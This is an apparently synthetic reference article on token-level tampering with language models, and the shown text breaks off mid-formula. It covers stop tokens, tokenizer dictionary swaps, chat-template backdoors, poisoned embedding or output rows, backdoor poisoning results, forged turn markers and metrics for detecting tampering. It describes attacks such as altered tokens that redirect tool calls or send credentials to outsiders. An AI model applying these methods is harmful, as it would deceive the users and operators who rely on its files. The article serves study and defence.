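# Token-Level Tampering in Language Models: Early Stopping, Endless Output and Hidden Ownership Marks

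## How a language model produces tokens and decides when to stop

Token-level tampering changes how a language model handles one or a few of the many thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. A token is a numbered piece of text, and a language model reads and writes everything as tokens. Some tokens also have functions other than spelling out words, such as marking the end of an answer. Changing a single token can therefore cut answers short, keep the model writing until something else stops it, or leave a hidden sign of ownership in its output.

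### From text to numbers

The tokenizer, a program distributed with the model, splits text into tokens and replaces each one with a number, its token ID. OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss, its family of downloadable models, gives an example in which the question is "What is 2 + 2?" and the model answers "2 + 2 = 4." The guide also gives this answer as the token IDs 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. Here 17 is the digit "2", 659 is a plus sign with the space before it, 220 is a space on its own, 314 is an equals sign with the space before it, 19 is "4" and 13 is the full stop. A ninth ID, 200002, follows as the signal to stop, and users should not see any text for it.

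A token's surface form is the string that the tokenizer shows for its ID. These strings are mostly chosen by an algorithm. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the introductory documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes the usual method, byte-level byte-pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible bytes as tokens and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. The word "tokenization", with the space before it, becomes two tokens, " token" and "ization". In Qwen3.8-27B, a recent Qwen model, a token covers 4.35 bytes of English on average, according to *One Byte, One Token* (2026). Because the method is a compression scheme, some tokens are fragments that make no sense alone and are not even valid text, so an odd-looking vocabulary entry is not evidence of tampering.

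### From numbers to the next token

The IDs are only labels, and the numerical distance between them has no useful meaning. The model therefore starts by looking up each ID in a table of vectors, which are lists of numbers adjusted during training. The vector for an input token is called its embedding row. The model's layers then combine the vectors of all the tokens so far and produce another vector at the last position, called the hidden state. The hidden state summarises the preceding text in the form most useful for predicting what comes next. In Qwen3.8-27B, it has 5,120 entries.

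To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of the hidden state and each row of a second table, which holds one output row per token. That is, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is the token's score, or logit, and a high score means that the token fits well as the next one.

Some models use the same table to read tokens and to write them. Press and Wolf recommended this "weight tying" in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), where it improved prediction and saved parameters. It remains standard in many small and medium models, including Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, while *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as large models with separate tables. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ties its tables but the 8-billion-parameter one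 does not. Tampering with a shared vector changes both how the model reads a token and how readily it writes it. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), Lopardo, Harish and colleagues found that shared tables resemble the output tables of comparable untied models more than their input tables, because the training signal from the output side dominates early in training.

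The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

probability of token *i* = exp(score of *i*) ÷ sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary

*Beyond Weight Tying* (2018), a paper on translation models, gives the same rule with a fixed number, a bias, added to each token's score.

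Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and vectors with two entries. It has just written "2 + 2 = 4", and its hidden state is (2, 1). One of the four tokens is the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, and the serving software stops generating when it appears. The EOS token's output row is (0.5, −1), so its score is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 0. If somebody changes only that row, to (2.5, −1), the EOS score rises to 4.

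| Token | Output row | Score | Probability | Score after the change | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "." | (1, 1) | 3 | 64.4% | 3 | 23.7% |
| " and" | (1, 0) | 2 | 23.7% | 2 | 8.7% |
| "!" | (0, 1) | 1 | 8.7% | 1 | 3.2% |
| EOS | (0.5, −1), then (2.5, −1) | 0 | 3.2% | 4 | 64.4% |

The scores of the other three tokens did not change, but their probabilities fell by almost two thirds because the four probabilities must add up to 100%. The ratios between those three probabilities stayed the same, so the full stop is still about 2.7 times as likely as " and". A model with one altered output row can therefore still write normal text between appearances of the altered token.

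The size of the effect also depends on context. With a hidden state of (0, 1), the old and new EOS rows both give a score of −1, so the change makes no difference.

Small differences in a score add up over a long answer. If the toy model had the same scores at every step (real models do not), it would reach its EOS token after an average of 31 tokens with the original row and fewer than two with the altered one. Lowering the EOS score to −5 instead would raise the average to nearly 4,500.

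The last step is to pick one token. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest score. It is the default in the Transformers library, according to *Text generation* by Hugging Face, the company that maintains the library and runs the largest site for sharing models. Under greedy decoding, the toy EOS token is never picked at this step if its score is 2.9 and always picked if its score is 3.1. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Before the softmax step, the scores are divided by a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the original toy scores, which raises the full stop's probability from 64% to about 86% and lowers that of EOS from 3.2% to 0.2%. The same tampered model can therefore behave quite differently for two people who use different settings.

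Serving software can also shift scores directly. Each request to vLLM, a widely used program for running models, can include a "logit bias", a number between −100 and 100 that vLLM adds to the score of a chosen token ID. This changes the score as in the toy example, but it leaves the weights unchanged and lasts for only one request.

After picking an ID, the software appends it to the sequence and repeats the whole computation for the next token. The tokenizer turns the IDs back into text. The answer about 2 + 2 took nine rounds, the last of which produced the stop token.

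### Special tokens and chat templates

The stop token is one of a small set of special tokens, or control tokens, which mark the structure of a text instead of encoding its wording. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) lists 151,643 regular tokens and 3 control tokens. Qwen2.5 had 22 control tokens, including 11 for images and video and others for tool use and code. Qwen3 has a vocabulary of 151,669, which would include 26 control tokens if the number of regular tokens stayed the same. Qwen2's embedding table is larger than its vocabulary because of how training is split across many machines, so some rows correspond to no token.

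A language model continues a single sequence of tokens, so a conversation must be converted into one before the model can process it. A chat template does this by putting special (control) tokens around each message to mark who is speaking and where the message ends. It usually finishes with the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that without these last tokens, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Models built from the same base model can need different templates. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are both based on Mistral-7B, but they mark speakers with different tokens, and either would perform drastically worse with the other's template.

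A model often has more than one token that marks an end. In the gpt-oss format, the model first writes a reasoning message and closes it with an end-of-message token (ID 200007). Generation should continue past this token, and software that stopped there would deliver the reasoning without the answer. The model emits token 200002, at which the software should stop, only after the final answer. A third token, 200012, also halts generation so that the software can run a tool, such as a web search, and feed back the result.

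Qwen's models also distinguish the end of a document from the end of a turn in a conversation. Strictly speaking, they have no EOS token, because Qwen does not append one in training. But most serving frameworks check for an EOS token and have no separate category for an end-of-turn token, so Qwen registers the end-of-turn token as EOS.

### Stopping as an agreement

Stopping therefore depends on both the model and the software that runs it. The model has to emit the stop token (EOS), which requires that token to have a high enough score at the right moment. The software has to have the token's ID on its list of stop signals, because the model processes EOS like any other token and can keep producing tokens after it. vLLM has a setting that ignores EOS and keeps generating, and another that prevents stopping before a minimum number of tokens.

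If either side fails, generation still stops at the length cap, the maximum number of tokens that the software lets the model generate. The default cap is only 20 tokens in Transformers and 16 in vLLM, unless the user or the model's own settings give another figure. One of Hugging Face's examples is a list of colours that breaks off after "purple, pink," as capped output typically does. Reasoning models need far higher caps. Qwen gives 38,912 tokens as the maximum length of a Qwen3 message in thinking mode, and 81,920 for a later version. A cap high enough for such answers also lets a model that has failed to stop run on for just as long.

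The token a model uses to end its answers can accidentally differ from the one its software stops on. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model that Meta released in 2024, ended its answers with the end-of-turn token from its chat template, but its configuration listed only the end-of-text token as the stop signal. Users reported in a Hugging Face discussion, *Update generation_config.json*, that the model finished its reply, emitted the right token and went on writing. A transcript posted by Techinix in *Not stopping after first generation* shows the model generating one assistant message after another, in which it apologises, thanks itself for the correction, waits for more text and eventually says goodbye twice.

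The proposed fix was to add one ID to one configuration file, leaving the weights unchanged. Meta's Llama organisation later closed Techinix's report as fixed by this change. Some users also had to correct settings in the chat program they used to run the model. A model can fail to stop for quite a few innocent reasons, and anyone who suspects tampering should rule these out first.

vLLM omits special tokens from the text it returns by default, so two answers that look identical may have ended differently, one at a stop token and the other at the length cap. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the token IDs, or at least the software's record of why generation ended.

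### What an open-weight release contains

The Llama case shows how much of a model's behaviour is set outside its weights. An open-weight release is a bundle of files that anyone can download. The weights are by far the largest part and include the embedding rows, the output rows and all the layers between. The tokenizer files hold the vocabulary, the rules for splitting text, the list of special tokens and, usually, the chat template. Configuration files describe the architecture, including whether the embedding and output tables are tied, and a separate generation configuration can set the stop IDs, the length cap, the temperature and other defaults. Hugging Face's *Generation* describes how the library reads these settings from the model's repository on the company's site. Each repository keeps its version history, so a user can pin a particular revision.

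The parts have to be compatible, but they are separate files, and someone can replace one without changing the rest. People routinely do this for good reasons. They fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data, merge several models by combining their weights, or replace the vocabulary with a tokenizer transplant, which computes vectors for another model's tokens. They often publish the result as a new bundle for others to build on, so a defect in one release can spread through many later ones.

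### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that stays dormant until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in the input. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes two main ways to plant one. An attacker can alter the model's weights, or mix doctored examples into the training data so that the model learns to associate the trigger with the attacker's chosen response. A successful backdoor must leave the model's performance on ordinary input close to that of a clean model, so the usual quality tests tend to miss it. The survey also explains that few users can afford to train a large model, so they depend on other people's models and training services. An attacker can prepare a backdoored model privately and publish it on a site like Hugging Face, where others may adopt it without knowing about the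 backdoor.

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate means little without a comparison. *BACKDOORLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested five data-poisoning methods on several chat models and reported the rate with and without the trigger. When the planted behaviour was a fixed refusal message, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced it on average 92% of the time with the trigger and 1.3% without. Steering the sentiment of its answers was much less reliable, succeeding 33% of the time with the trigger and 2% without.

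On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. The tampered model complied 89% of the time on average when the trigger was present, only about six percentage points more than the untampered model's 83% on the same test.

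## What can be altered, and what role the token then plays

Token-level tampering is a deliberate and concealed change to a model's artifacts that alters how the model or the software around it handles one or a few particular tokens. The artifacts are the files in the release bundle (tokenizer, chat template, settings and weights) and the copy of the weights that a server holds in memory while the model runs. The definition excludes clever prompts, badly trained tokens, mistaken settings and marks that the model's owner has announced, all of which can look like tampering to a user.

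Cases of tampering differ in where the change is made and what role the affected token plays. The location determines who can make the change and which file, if any, would show it. The token's role determines when the effect appears and who is likely to notice it.

### Where the change sits

The map between token IDs and strings is usually a plain text file, which the software uses for both the prompt and the answer. In the earlier example, ID 19 stood for "4". If somebody changed that string to "5", the model would compute the same answer, but the user would read "2 + 2 = 5". If somebody instead swapped the entries for the plus and minus signs, a user's "2 + 2" would reach the model as "2 − 2". The swap would also apply to the output, so the model's correct reply, "2 − 2 = 0", would reach the user as "2 + 2 = 0".

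*Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, a post from NVIDIA's AI red team, distinguishes these two effects as encoding attacks, which corrupt what the model reads, and decoding attacks, which corrupt what it has written. A tokenizer should give each string a unique ID, but common tokenizer software does not check this, so two words with opposite meanings can share an ID without causing an error.

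Special-token settings such as the stop list are plain data, but a chat template is a small program that runs on every request and can contain conditions. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered templates to add a hidden instruction to the prompt, ahead of anything the operator had written, whenever the user's message contained a chosen phrase. Across eighteen models from seven families, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase was present, with no measurable loss when it was absent. *BadTemplate* (2026), from a different team, also uses a modified template to insert instructions into the system prompt, which models treat as high-priority. The attack by Fogel and colleagues is a borderline case of token-level tampering, because the template matches the trigger phrase as text before the tokenizer runs, and the model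 then follows an instruction.

An attacker can also change only a single token's vectors. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) replaced one embedding row in BERT, an older model that they used to classify sentences. The model then gave sentences containing the corresponding rare word whatever label the researchers had chosen. A model looks up an embedding row only when its token is in the input, so predictions on text without that word did not change.

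Output rows are less isolated. As in the toy example, changing one usually shifts the probabilities of the other tokens too, even in answers where the altered token never appears. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes only the output row of the EOS token. It assumes an attacker who flips bits of that row in the server's memory, which would leave the file on disk intact. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead targets tokenizer transplants, in which a donor model supplies the tokens and a base model receives them. It adds a new row to the donor to create a breaker token, which the donor almost never emits but the base may emit often after the transplant.

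Finally, an attacker can alter the weights as a whole, usually through training. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on examples that paired a trigger with answers lacking an EOS token, which taught the models to keep writing when the trigger appeared. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data was enough to make a trigger produce gibberish, and that without the trigger the models behaved indistinguishably from clean ones. *BadToken* (2025) describes training image-and-text models to substitute or add particular output tokens when the trigger is present. These changes are not confined to a single dictionary entry or table row, so comparing tokenizer files would miss them.

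The places also differ in the access an attacker needs. Fogel and colleagues point out that poisoning a model requires some access to its training and planting a hidden system prompt requires control of its deployment, but modifying a template requires only the ability to publish a file that other people will download. The same is true of editing a tokenizer. NVIDIA notes that an attacker can also alter a tokenizer after it has been downloaded if they can write to the folder where the computer stores it, even if the original on the hosting site is intact.

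### What the token does afterwards

An input trigger takes effect when the model or the template processes it. Someone has to put it in the prompt, but it may be an ordinary word that users type every day. An emitted token does its harm when a person or another program reads the output.

A control signal affects generation itself. EOS is the main example, but reasoning models also have a token that ends their thinking and begins the answer. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) tested gpt-oss and Qwen3, which divide much of their computation among sub-networks called experts. Disabling the experts most closely associated with the end-of-thinking token generally made the models think for longer. In the most extreme case, the model used its whole token budget and never gave the expected answer.

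Some attacks involve two tokens in different roles. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, one token triggers the behaviour and the absence of another, EOS, causes the harm, so the table lists their work under control signals.

| Place of the change | Role of the token | Published example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID–string map | Input trigger | Training-free lexical backdoor (2023) | The model reads a different word from the one the user wrote |
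| ID–string map | Emitted token | HiddenLayer's tokenizer demonstration (2026) | The user or a tool receives different text from what the model chose |
| Settings or template | Input trigger | Fogel and colleagues | A phrase adds a hidden instruction to the prompt |
| Settings or template | Control signal | Llama 3 8B Instruct's stop list (an accident) | The software misses the end of the answer |
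| Token's vectors | Input trigger | Yang and colleagues | A rare word forces a chosen label |
| Token's vectors | Emitted token | Liu and colleagues | A planted token appears after a transplant |
| Token's vectors | Control signal | Yan and colleagues | The model rarely or never emits EOS |
| Weights, through training | Input trigger | *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | A trigger produces gibberish |
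| Weights, through training | Emitted token | *BadToken* | The model substitutes or adds output tokens |
| Weights, through training | Control signal | Gao and colleagues | A trigger keeps the model from stopping |

One attack can alter more than one component. A breaker token, for example, has a planted vector that determines how often it appears and a string, assigned to its ID, that determines what the reader sees. Liu and colleagues describe how the same basic construction can fill the output with repetitions, insert an insult into an otherwise readable answer, or add a covert tag.

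The length of the input can also trigger a backdoor, as in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), so the prompt need not contain any suspicious word. This is tampering, but it is token-level only if the behaviour it triggers depends on a particular token in the output.

### The training-free lexical backdoor of 2023

Before 2023, planting a backdoor in a language model generally meant training at least some of its weights. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* that an attacker could instead edit the tokenizer's dictionary without changing any weights. They say they were the first to study this risk in openly released models.

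The attack works because a trained model associates meanings with token IDs and never receives the spelling. Suppose somebody swaps the tokenizer's dictionary entries for "good" and "bad". When a reviewer writes "The food was good", the tokenizer now supplies the ID that meant "bad" during training, and the model, though working as intended, classifies the review as negative.

Huang and colleagues tested two versions. In the first, they swapped target words with other words, and for the sentiment test they chose pairs as far apart in meaning as possible. In the second, they altered the dictionary so that the tokenizer kept the target word but added one or more words beside it, which let them attach a judgement to a name.

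They tried both on nine models, three for each of three tasks, covering the three main methods of building a tokenizer. With exchanged words, the results were:

| Task | Attack success rate | Change in ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the sentiment of reviews | 78–87% | Classification score (AUC) fell by 0.7 points on average |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 100% | Accuracy score (F1) fell by less than 0.25 points |
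| Translating English news into German | 100% | None on sentences without the target words |

The perfect score for finding names was easy to achieve, because the exchange had removed the name from the text the model received. The test counted a success when the model failed to identify a name correctly. Reversing the sentiment of a whole review is harder, since the other words still express the writer's opinion.

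Adding words was somewhat less reliable in the first two tasks, with success rates of 70% to 97% for sentiment and 80% to 92% for names. It also hurt ordinary performance more, lowering the name-finding score by up to 4.3 points when the researchers inserted three words. They attribute this damage to the altered dictionary pieces, which also appear when the tokenizer splits unrelated text.

The sentiment results leave the size of the effect uncertain. Every success rate on one of the two review collections is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that very few test sentences contained the target words and that a single sentence could move the rate by about three percentage points. The results also give no rate for the original tokenizer on the same sentences, and even a clean classifier gets some reviews wrong. The mechanism is not in doubt, because anyone can see the changed IDs before the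 model runs.

The translation results show that an ordinary quality score can easily miss the change. Even on sentences that contained the exchanged words, BLEU, the usual score for overlap with a human translation, fell by less than one point on its scale of 0 to 100. Most of each sentence was still right, and BLEU gives no extra weight to the name of the person the sentence is about.

Swapping two dictionary entries always has side effects, because the second word in each pair also changes its meaning for the model. This probably explains some of the small losses in ordinary performance. Six of the nine models output labels, so the altered dictionary affected only how they read their input. A chat model would also use it to write its replies, as in the "2 + 2 = 0" example, and the 2023 results do not show how noticeable that would be.

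### HiddenLayer's demonstration of May 2026

*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) applies the same kind of change to the output of a modern model, Microsoft's openly released Phi-4. Each demonstration changes the surface form of a single token. The post comes from HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems and so benefits when customers take such risks seriously.

The weights are unchanged, and the model chooses the same next ID as it would with the original tokenizer. The substitution happens when the software converts that ID to text, which is the last step before the output reaches a user or another program. Checking the weights or the prompt would therefore reveal nothing wrong.

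Divyanshu focuses on agents, models whose output includes calls to software tools. A person who reads a strange phrase in a chat may ignore it and ask again, but a tool carries out any valid command it receives. In three demonstrations, a changed surface form redirected web addresses, replaced a harmless command with a damaging one, and added a tool call the user had not requested. The added call could send passwords and other credentials to an outsider.

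The post shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rates or number of trials. A high success rate is plausible because once the model emits the altered ID, the software prints the altered string every time, and the model cannot refuse. The main uncertainty is whether the model will emit that ID where the attacker needs it. Tool calls follow a rigid format, which makes some of their tokens very predictable.

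The same property makes such a change harder to hide. The change has no trigger, so the altered string appears wherever the model uses that token, including in ordinary conversation. When the model in the demonstration reported on the command it had run, its report also contained the replacement, because the same dictionary entry decoded both. A user who reads the output carefully has a reasonable chance of noticing, but detection is much less likely when an automated system passes tool calls along without showing them to anyone.

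Divyanshu says the approach works with three common model file formats. It would not affect a system that decodes the IDs with its own trusted copy of the tokenizer, since that system never uses the altered file. NVIDIA warns that logs containing only input and output strings may not reveal the tampering, because the discrepancy is between the strings and the IDs.

### Intent, concealment and the hard cases

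Yang and colleagues define a backdoor only by how the model behaves with and without the trigger, while *BadTemplate* also requires the attack to be harmful and stealthy. The difference matters for token-level changes because model owners, careless engineers and attackers can all produce similar behaviour.

Concealment here means that the people who rely on the model have not been told about the change, whether or not its effect is hard to find. The breaker token that fills an answer with repetitions is obvious once it appears, but its maker has still concealed it from anyone who downloads the donor. Conversely, researchers may publish a full description of a backdoor that no ordinary test would reveal.

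| Case | Change to an artifact? | Intent to cause the effect? | Concealed from users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered tokenizer passed off as the original | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial prompt to an untouched model | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Under-trained "glitch" token | No | No | No, though often unknown |
| Honest configuration error | Yes | No | No |
| Owner's disclosed mark | Yes | Yes | No |

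An adversarial prompt can imitate the control tokens that mark the start of a new message, so that text from a user looks to the model like a separate turn in the conversation. To find out why these forgeries work, *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) kept the injected instruction the same and changed only the marker before it: no marker, one spelled out as ordinary text, or the model's real reserved token. It also tested a system message telling the model to treat the user's text as data. On the models where this message stopped a plain injected instruction, it did not stop one in a forged turn.

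Using the forged marker is not tampering, even though the marker acts as a control signal and its writer has bad intentions. The model's files are exactly as its maker released them, and the effect ends with the conversation. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) makes a similar distinction in that it sorts 41 patterns of risky behaviour in models running under their default settings and excludes attacks on the training data. The distinction matters in practice because replacing the model's files with clean copies does nothing against an adversarial prompt.

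Glitch tokens are harder to classify, because the fault is in the model. HiddenLayer's *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* explains that developers may build a tokenizer from text that differs from the model's later training data. The vocabulary can then contain tokens that rarely appear in training, so the model never learns suitable vectors for them. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2024) describes glitch tokens as under-trained tokens that cause hallucinations and can help users bypass a model's safety training.

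A glitch token meets none of the three conditions, because nobody altered its vector after training or chose what it would do. It can still resemble a planted input trigger, since in both cases one odd string in the prompt makes the model misbehave. Someone who discovers a glitch token can exploit it, but doing so is a form of adversarial prompting.

An honest configuration error also involves an artifact with the wrong contents. The stop list for Llama 3 8B Instruct was incomplete, for example, and an attacker who wanted the model to keep generating could have made the identical change. The list came from Meta, so comparing a downloaded copy with the official release would have shown no difference. Users discussed the fault openly and Meta's Llama organisation accepted the correction, which is good evidence that the fault was neither intended nor concealed.

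Mistakes of this sort can also affect safety. Fogel and colleagues cite an earlier study, *ChatBug*, in which a mismatch between the chat templates used in training and deployment led models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. *When Tokenizers Drift*, a post by Verma and Zhang for the security company Trend Micro, explains that a change in tokenizer behaviour can raise costs and reduce performance whether it comes from an unseen flaw or from an attacker, so the damage alone is little evidence of motive.

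The content of the change is better evidence of intent. A missing stop ID has many innocent explanations, but there are hardly any for a dictionary entry that contains a working command to send credentials elsewhere. Most cases fall between these, and an investigator can usually establish that a file differs from the original long before learning why. It makes sense to repair the difference as a fault at once, and to accuse someone only when there is evidence about who made the change and what they told others.

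An owner's disclosed mark meets the first two conditions but not the third. The owner has deliberately changed the model so that its output, or its answer to a secret prompt, shows where it came from. The mark counts as disclosed if users know that it exists and how it affects the output, even if the key or prompt stays secret. A stranger who secretly planted the same mark in somebody else's model would be tampering, even if the text were harmless. Liu and colleagues list this kind of covert tag among the possible abuses of breaker tokens, since it could make a model appear to carry a mark that its owner never put there.

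If the owner does not disclose an ownership mark, it is a deliberate and concealed change, and a user who discovers it cannot tell it from an attacker's. Under this definition, it counts as tampering until the owner acknowledges it.

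## Measuring a manipulated token in generated text

Researchers use several measures because no single one captures every effect a manipulated token can have. A model can score normally on one measure and show an obvious fault on another.

### What the measures count

| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence emission rate (SER) | Share of outputs that contain the token at least once | Whether the token appears once or fills the output |
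| Token share | The token's share of all generated tokens | How many outputs contain it, since one long loop can dominate the total |
| Output coherence | A rating, usually from another model, of how well the text hangs together | A short tag or a single changed word in a fluent answer |
| Early-stop rate | Share of outputs that end at a stop token before the answer is complete | Answers that lose their last part but still look finished |
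| Length-cap rate | Share of outputs that reach the length cap without a stop token | Whether the model was looping or simply had more to write |
| Repeated n-gram rate | How much of an output consists of short sequences that have already occurred in it | Loops that use different words each time |
| Attack success rate | Share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, with and without the trigger | Any trigger or behaviour that the test does not include |

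Two models with the same SER can write very different text. Suppose a manipulated token has the surface form ◆, the length cap is 16 tokens, and two invented models answer a question about the capital of France. Model A repeats the token until it reaches the cap, while Model B gives a good answer and adds one tag. If both do the same on every prompt, the measures are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
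| Output | ◆◆◆◆◆◆◆◆◆◆◆◆◆◆◆◆ | The capital of France is Paris. ◆ |
| SER | 100% | 100% |
| Token share | 100% | 12.5% (1 of 8, not counting EOS) |
| Length-cap rate | 100% | 0% |
| Repeated n-gram rate | Almost 1 | 0 |

In a 250-token answer, Model B's tag would have a token share of only 0.4%, but its SER would still be 100%. Liu and colleagues published real outputs of both kinds.

Token share can also mislead when used alone. If 99 normal answers have 100 tokens each and one answer repeats the manipulated token 9,900 times, the token share is 50% although the SER is only 1%.

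An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, combine runs of two, three and four into one score:

repetition = 1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄

Here D₂ is the number of different two-word runs divided by the total number of two-word runs, and D₃ and D₄ are the same ratios for three-word and four-word runs. A text with no repeated runs scores 0. The text "yes no yes no yes no yes no" has seven two-word runs but only two different ones, "yes no" and "no yes", and its score is 1 − 2/7 × 2/6 × 2/5, or about 0.96.

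A loop at the end of a long answer raises the score much less. If 900 tokens of unrepetitive text precede 100 copies of one token, the score is only about 0.27. Tables, code and song lyrics are legitimately repetitive, and common phrases recur in any long text, so evaluators need to compare the score with that of a clean model's answers to the same prompts.

Long or repetitive output alone is not evidence of tampering. Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models for excessive length and repetition, and two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for excessive length only. They found prompts that caused at least one of these faults in every model.

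Coherence scores are the least reliable of the seven measures. Liu and colleagues used UniEval, an automatic evaluator that scores from 0 to 1. In one case, output consisting entirely of the breaker token still scored 0.62, compared with 0.78 after a clean transplant and 0.999 for the original model. In another, the token appeared in 66% of outputs, yet average coherence was slightly higher than before the attack.

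Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) built *MarkMyWords*, a benchmark for text watermarks in which another language model rates each answer. They used the ratings only to compare marked with unmarked text because the absolute values meant little. They also acknowledged that language models used as judges may prefer longer answers, which would be a serious flaw in a test for models that fail to stop.

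Measuring an early-stop rate requires the software's record of why generation ended and a rule for what counts as a complete answer, since "Yes." can be one. A reasonable rule is to flag any answer less than half as long as the clean model's answer to the same prompt, and then read it. The length-cap rate is informative only if the cap is well above the length of normal answers. With the Transformers default of 20 tokens, most clean models would fail the test.

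### Attack success needs four rates

An attack success rate with the trigger has at least two baselines: the same model without the trigger, and an untampered model with it. Li and colleagues' results for compliance with harmful requests show that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. The figures for the tampered models are averages over five attacks.

| Model | Untampered, no trigger | Untampered, with trigger | Tampered, no trigger | Tampered, with trigger |
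|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21% | 26% | 33% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84% | 83% | 58% | 89% |

Adding the trigger to the tampered Mistral model raised compliance by 31 percentage points, but that gap overstates the backdoor's strength. Most of it exists because the tampering made the model less compliant without the trigger. With the trigger, the model was only slightly more compliant than the untampered one. The Llama result is much stronger evidence of a working backdoor, although the tampering also made that model somewhat more compliant without the trigger.

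The success rate also depends on how success is defined. In a sentiment classification test, the untampered Llama model had a "success" rate of 52% without the trigger, as one might expect when there are only two labels and the attacker wants one of them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates involve quantities that are not comparable or rely on measurements of low validity. A rate for a fixed refusal message and a rate for harmful answers should therefore not be ranked together.

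SER is a kind of attack success rate that counts the token's appearance as a success. Liu and colleagues prefer the neutral name because they calculate it for both the attacked base and the donor, and the attacker wants the donor's rate to be near zero.

### Why SER depends on output length

Suppose that a model has the same probability *q* of choosing a token at every step. The probability that it does not choose the token at one step is 1 − *q*. The probability that it avoids the token for *T* steps in a row is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *T* times, so the probability that the token appears at least once is:

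SER = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*

For a 256-token output, the SER is about 0.92 when *q* = 0.01 and about 0.23 when *q* = 0.001. The table also covers outputs of 20 tokens (the Transformers default cap), 2,000 tokens, and 38,912 tokens (the maximum length of a Qwen3 message in thinking mode).

| Probability per step | SER at 20 tokens | At 256 | At 2,000 | At 38,912 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18% | 92% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
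| 0.001 | 2% | 23% | 86% | Almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 18% | 98% |

The expected token share equals *q*, so it is constant across each row. A token that seems negligible in short answers can therefore appear in nearly every long reasoning trace without any change to the model.

*T* is the number of tokens the model generates, and the cap only sets its maximum. If the model in the first row usually finished after 40 tokens, its SER would be about 33% even with a cap of 256. Tampering that delays the end of an answer also raises the SER of all other tokens, because each has more chances to appear.

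In practice, *q* varies between steps and between prompts. If *q* is 0.02 on half the prompts and zero on the other half, the average is still 0.01, but the SER over 256 tokens is 50% instead of 92%. The formula is even less accurate for a tag that appears only at the end of an answer, since the tag's probability is close to zero until the last step and may then be close to one.

Liu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the SER that allows for exceptional steps. If the token's probability is at most *q* at ordinary steps, and each step has at most a δ chance of being exceptional, the SER is at most 1 − (1 − *q*)^*T* + δ*T*. With *q* and δ both at 0.0001, the bound for 256 tokens is about 5%. The bound may not hold for kinds of prompts that weren't used to estimate δ, because they could make exceptional steps more common.

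The sampling settings also matter. Liu and colleagues generated one output of up to 256 tokens for each of 256 prompts per dataset, with a temperature of 1 and a "top-p" of 0.9. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order from most to least likely until their combined probability reaches the chosen total, then discards the rest. In the toy vocabulary from the start of this reference, the full stop, " and" and "!" together reach 96.8%, so a top-p of 0.9 would reduce the original EOS token's probability from 3.2% to zero.

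The choice of prompts can matter more than the settings. One breaker token appeared in 14% of answers to general instructions, 37% of those to reading questions and 77% of those to mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues summarise such results by the highest of the three rates. The highest rate is a strict test of whether the donor model avoids producing the token, but it shows the attack on the base model at its most successful. A fair comparison of two models needs the same prompts, sampling settings and cap for both.

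The counting method can also introduce errors. Liu and colleagues searched the decoded text for the token's string, which works if the string is unusual. If an attacker made the token decode to a common word, the search would also count ordinary uses of that word. Counting token IDs avoids this problem.

### What a zero means

If a token does not appear in any of 256 outputs, its measured SER is zero, but its true SER may not be. The usual 95% error bar for a measured rate *r* from *N* outputs is:

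*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *N*)

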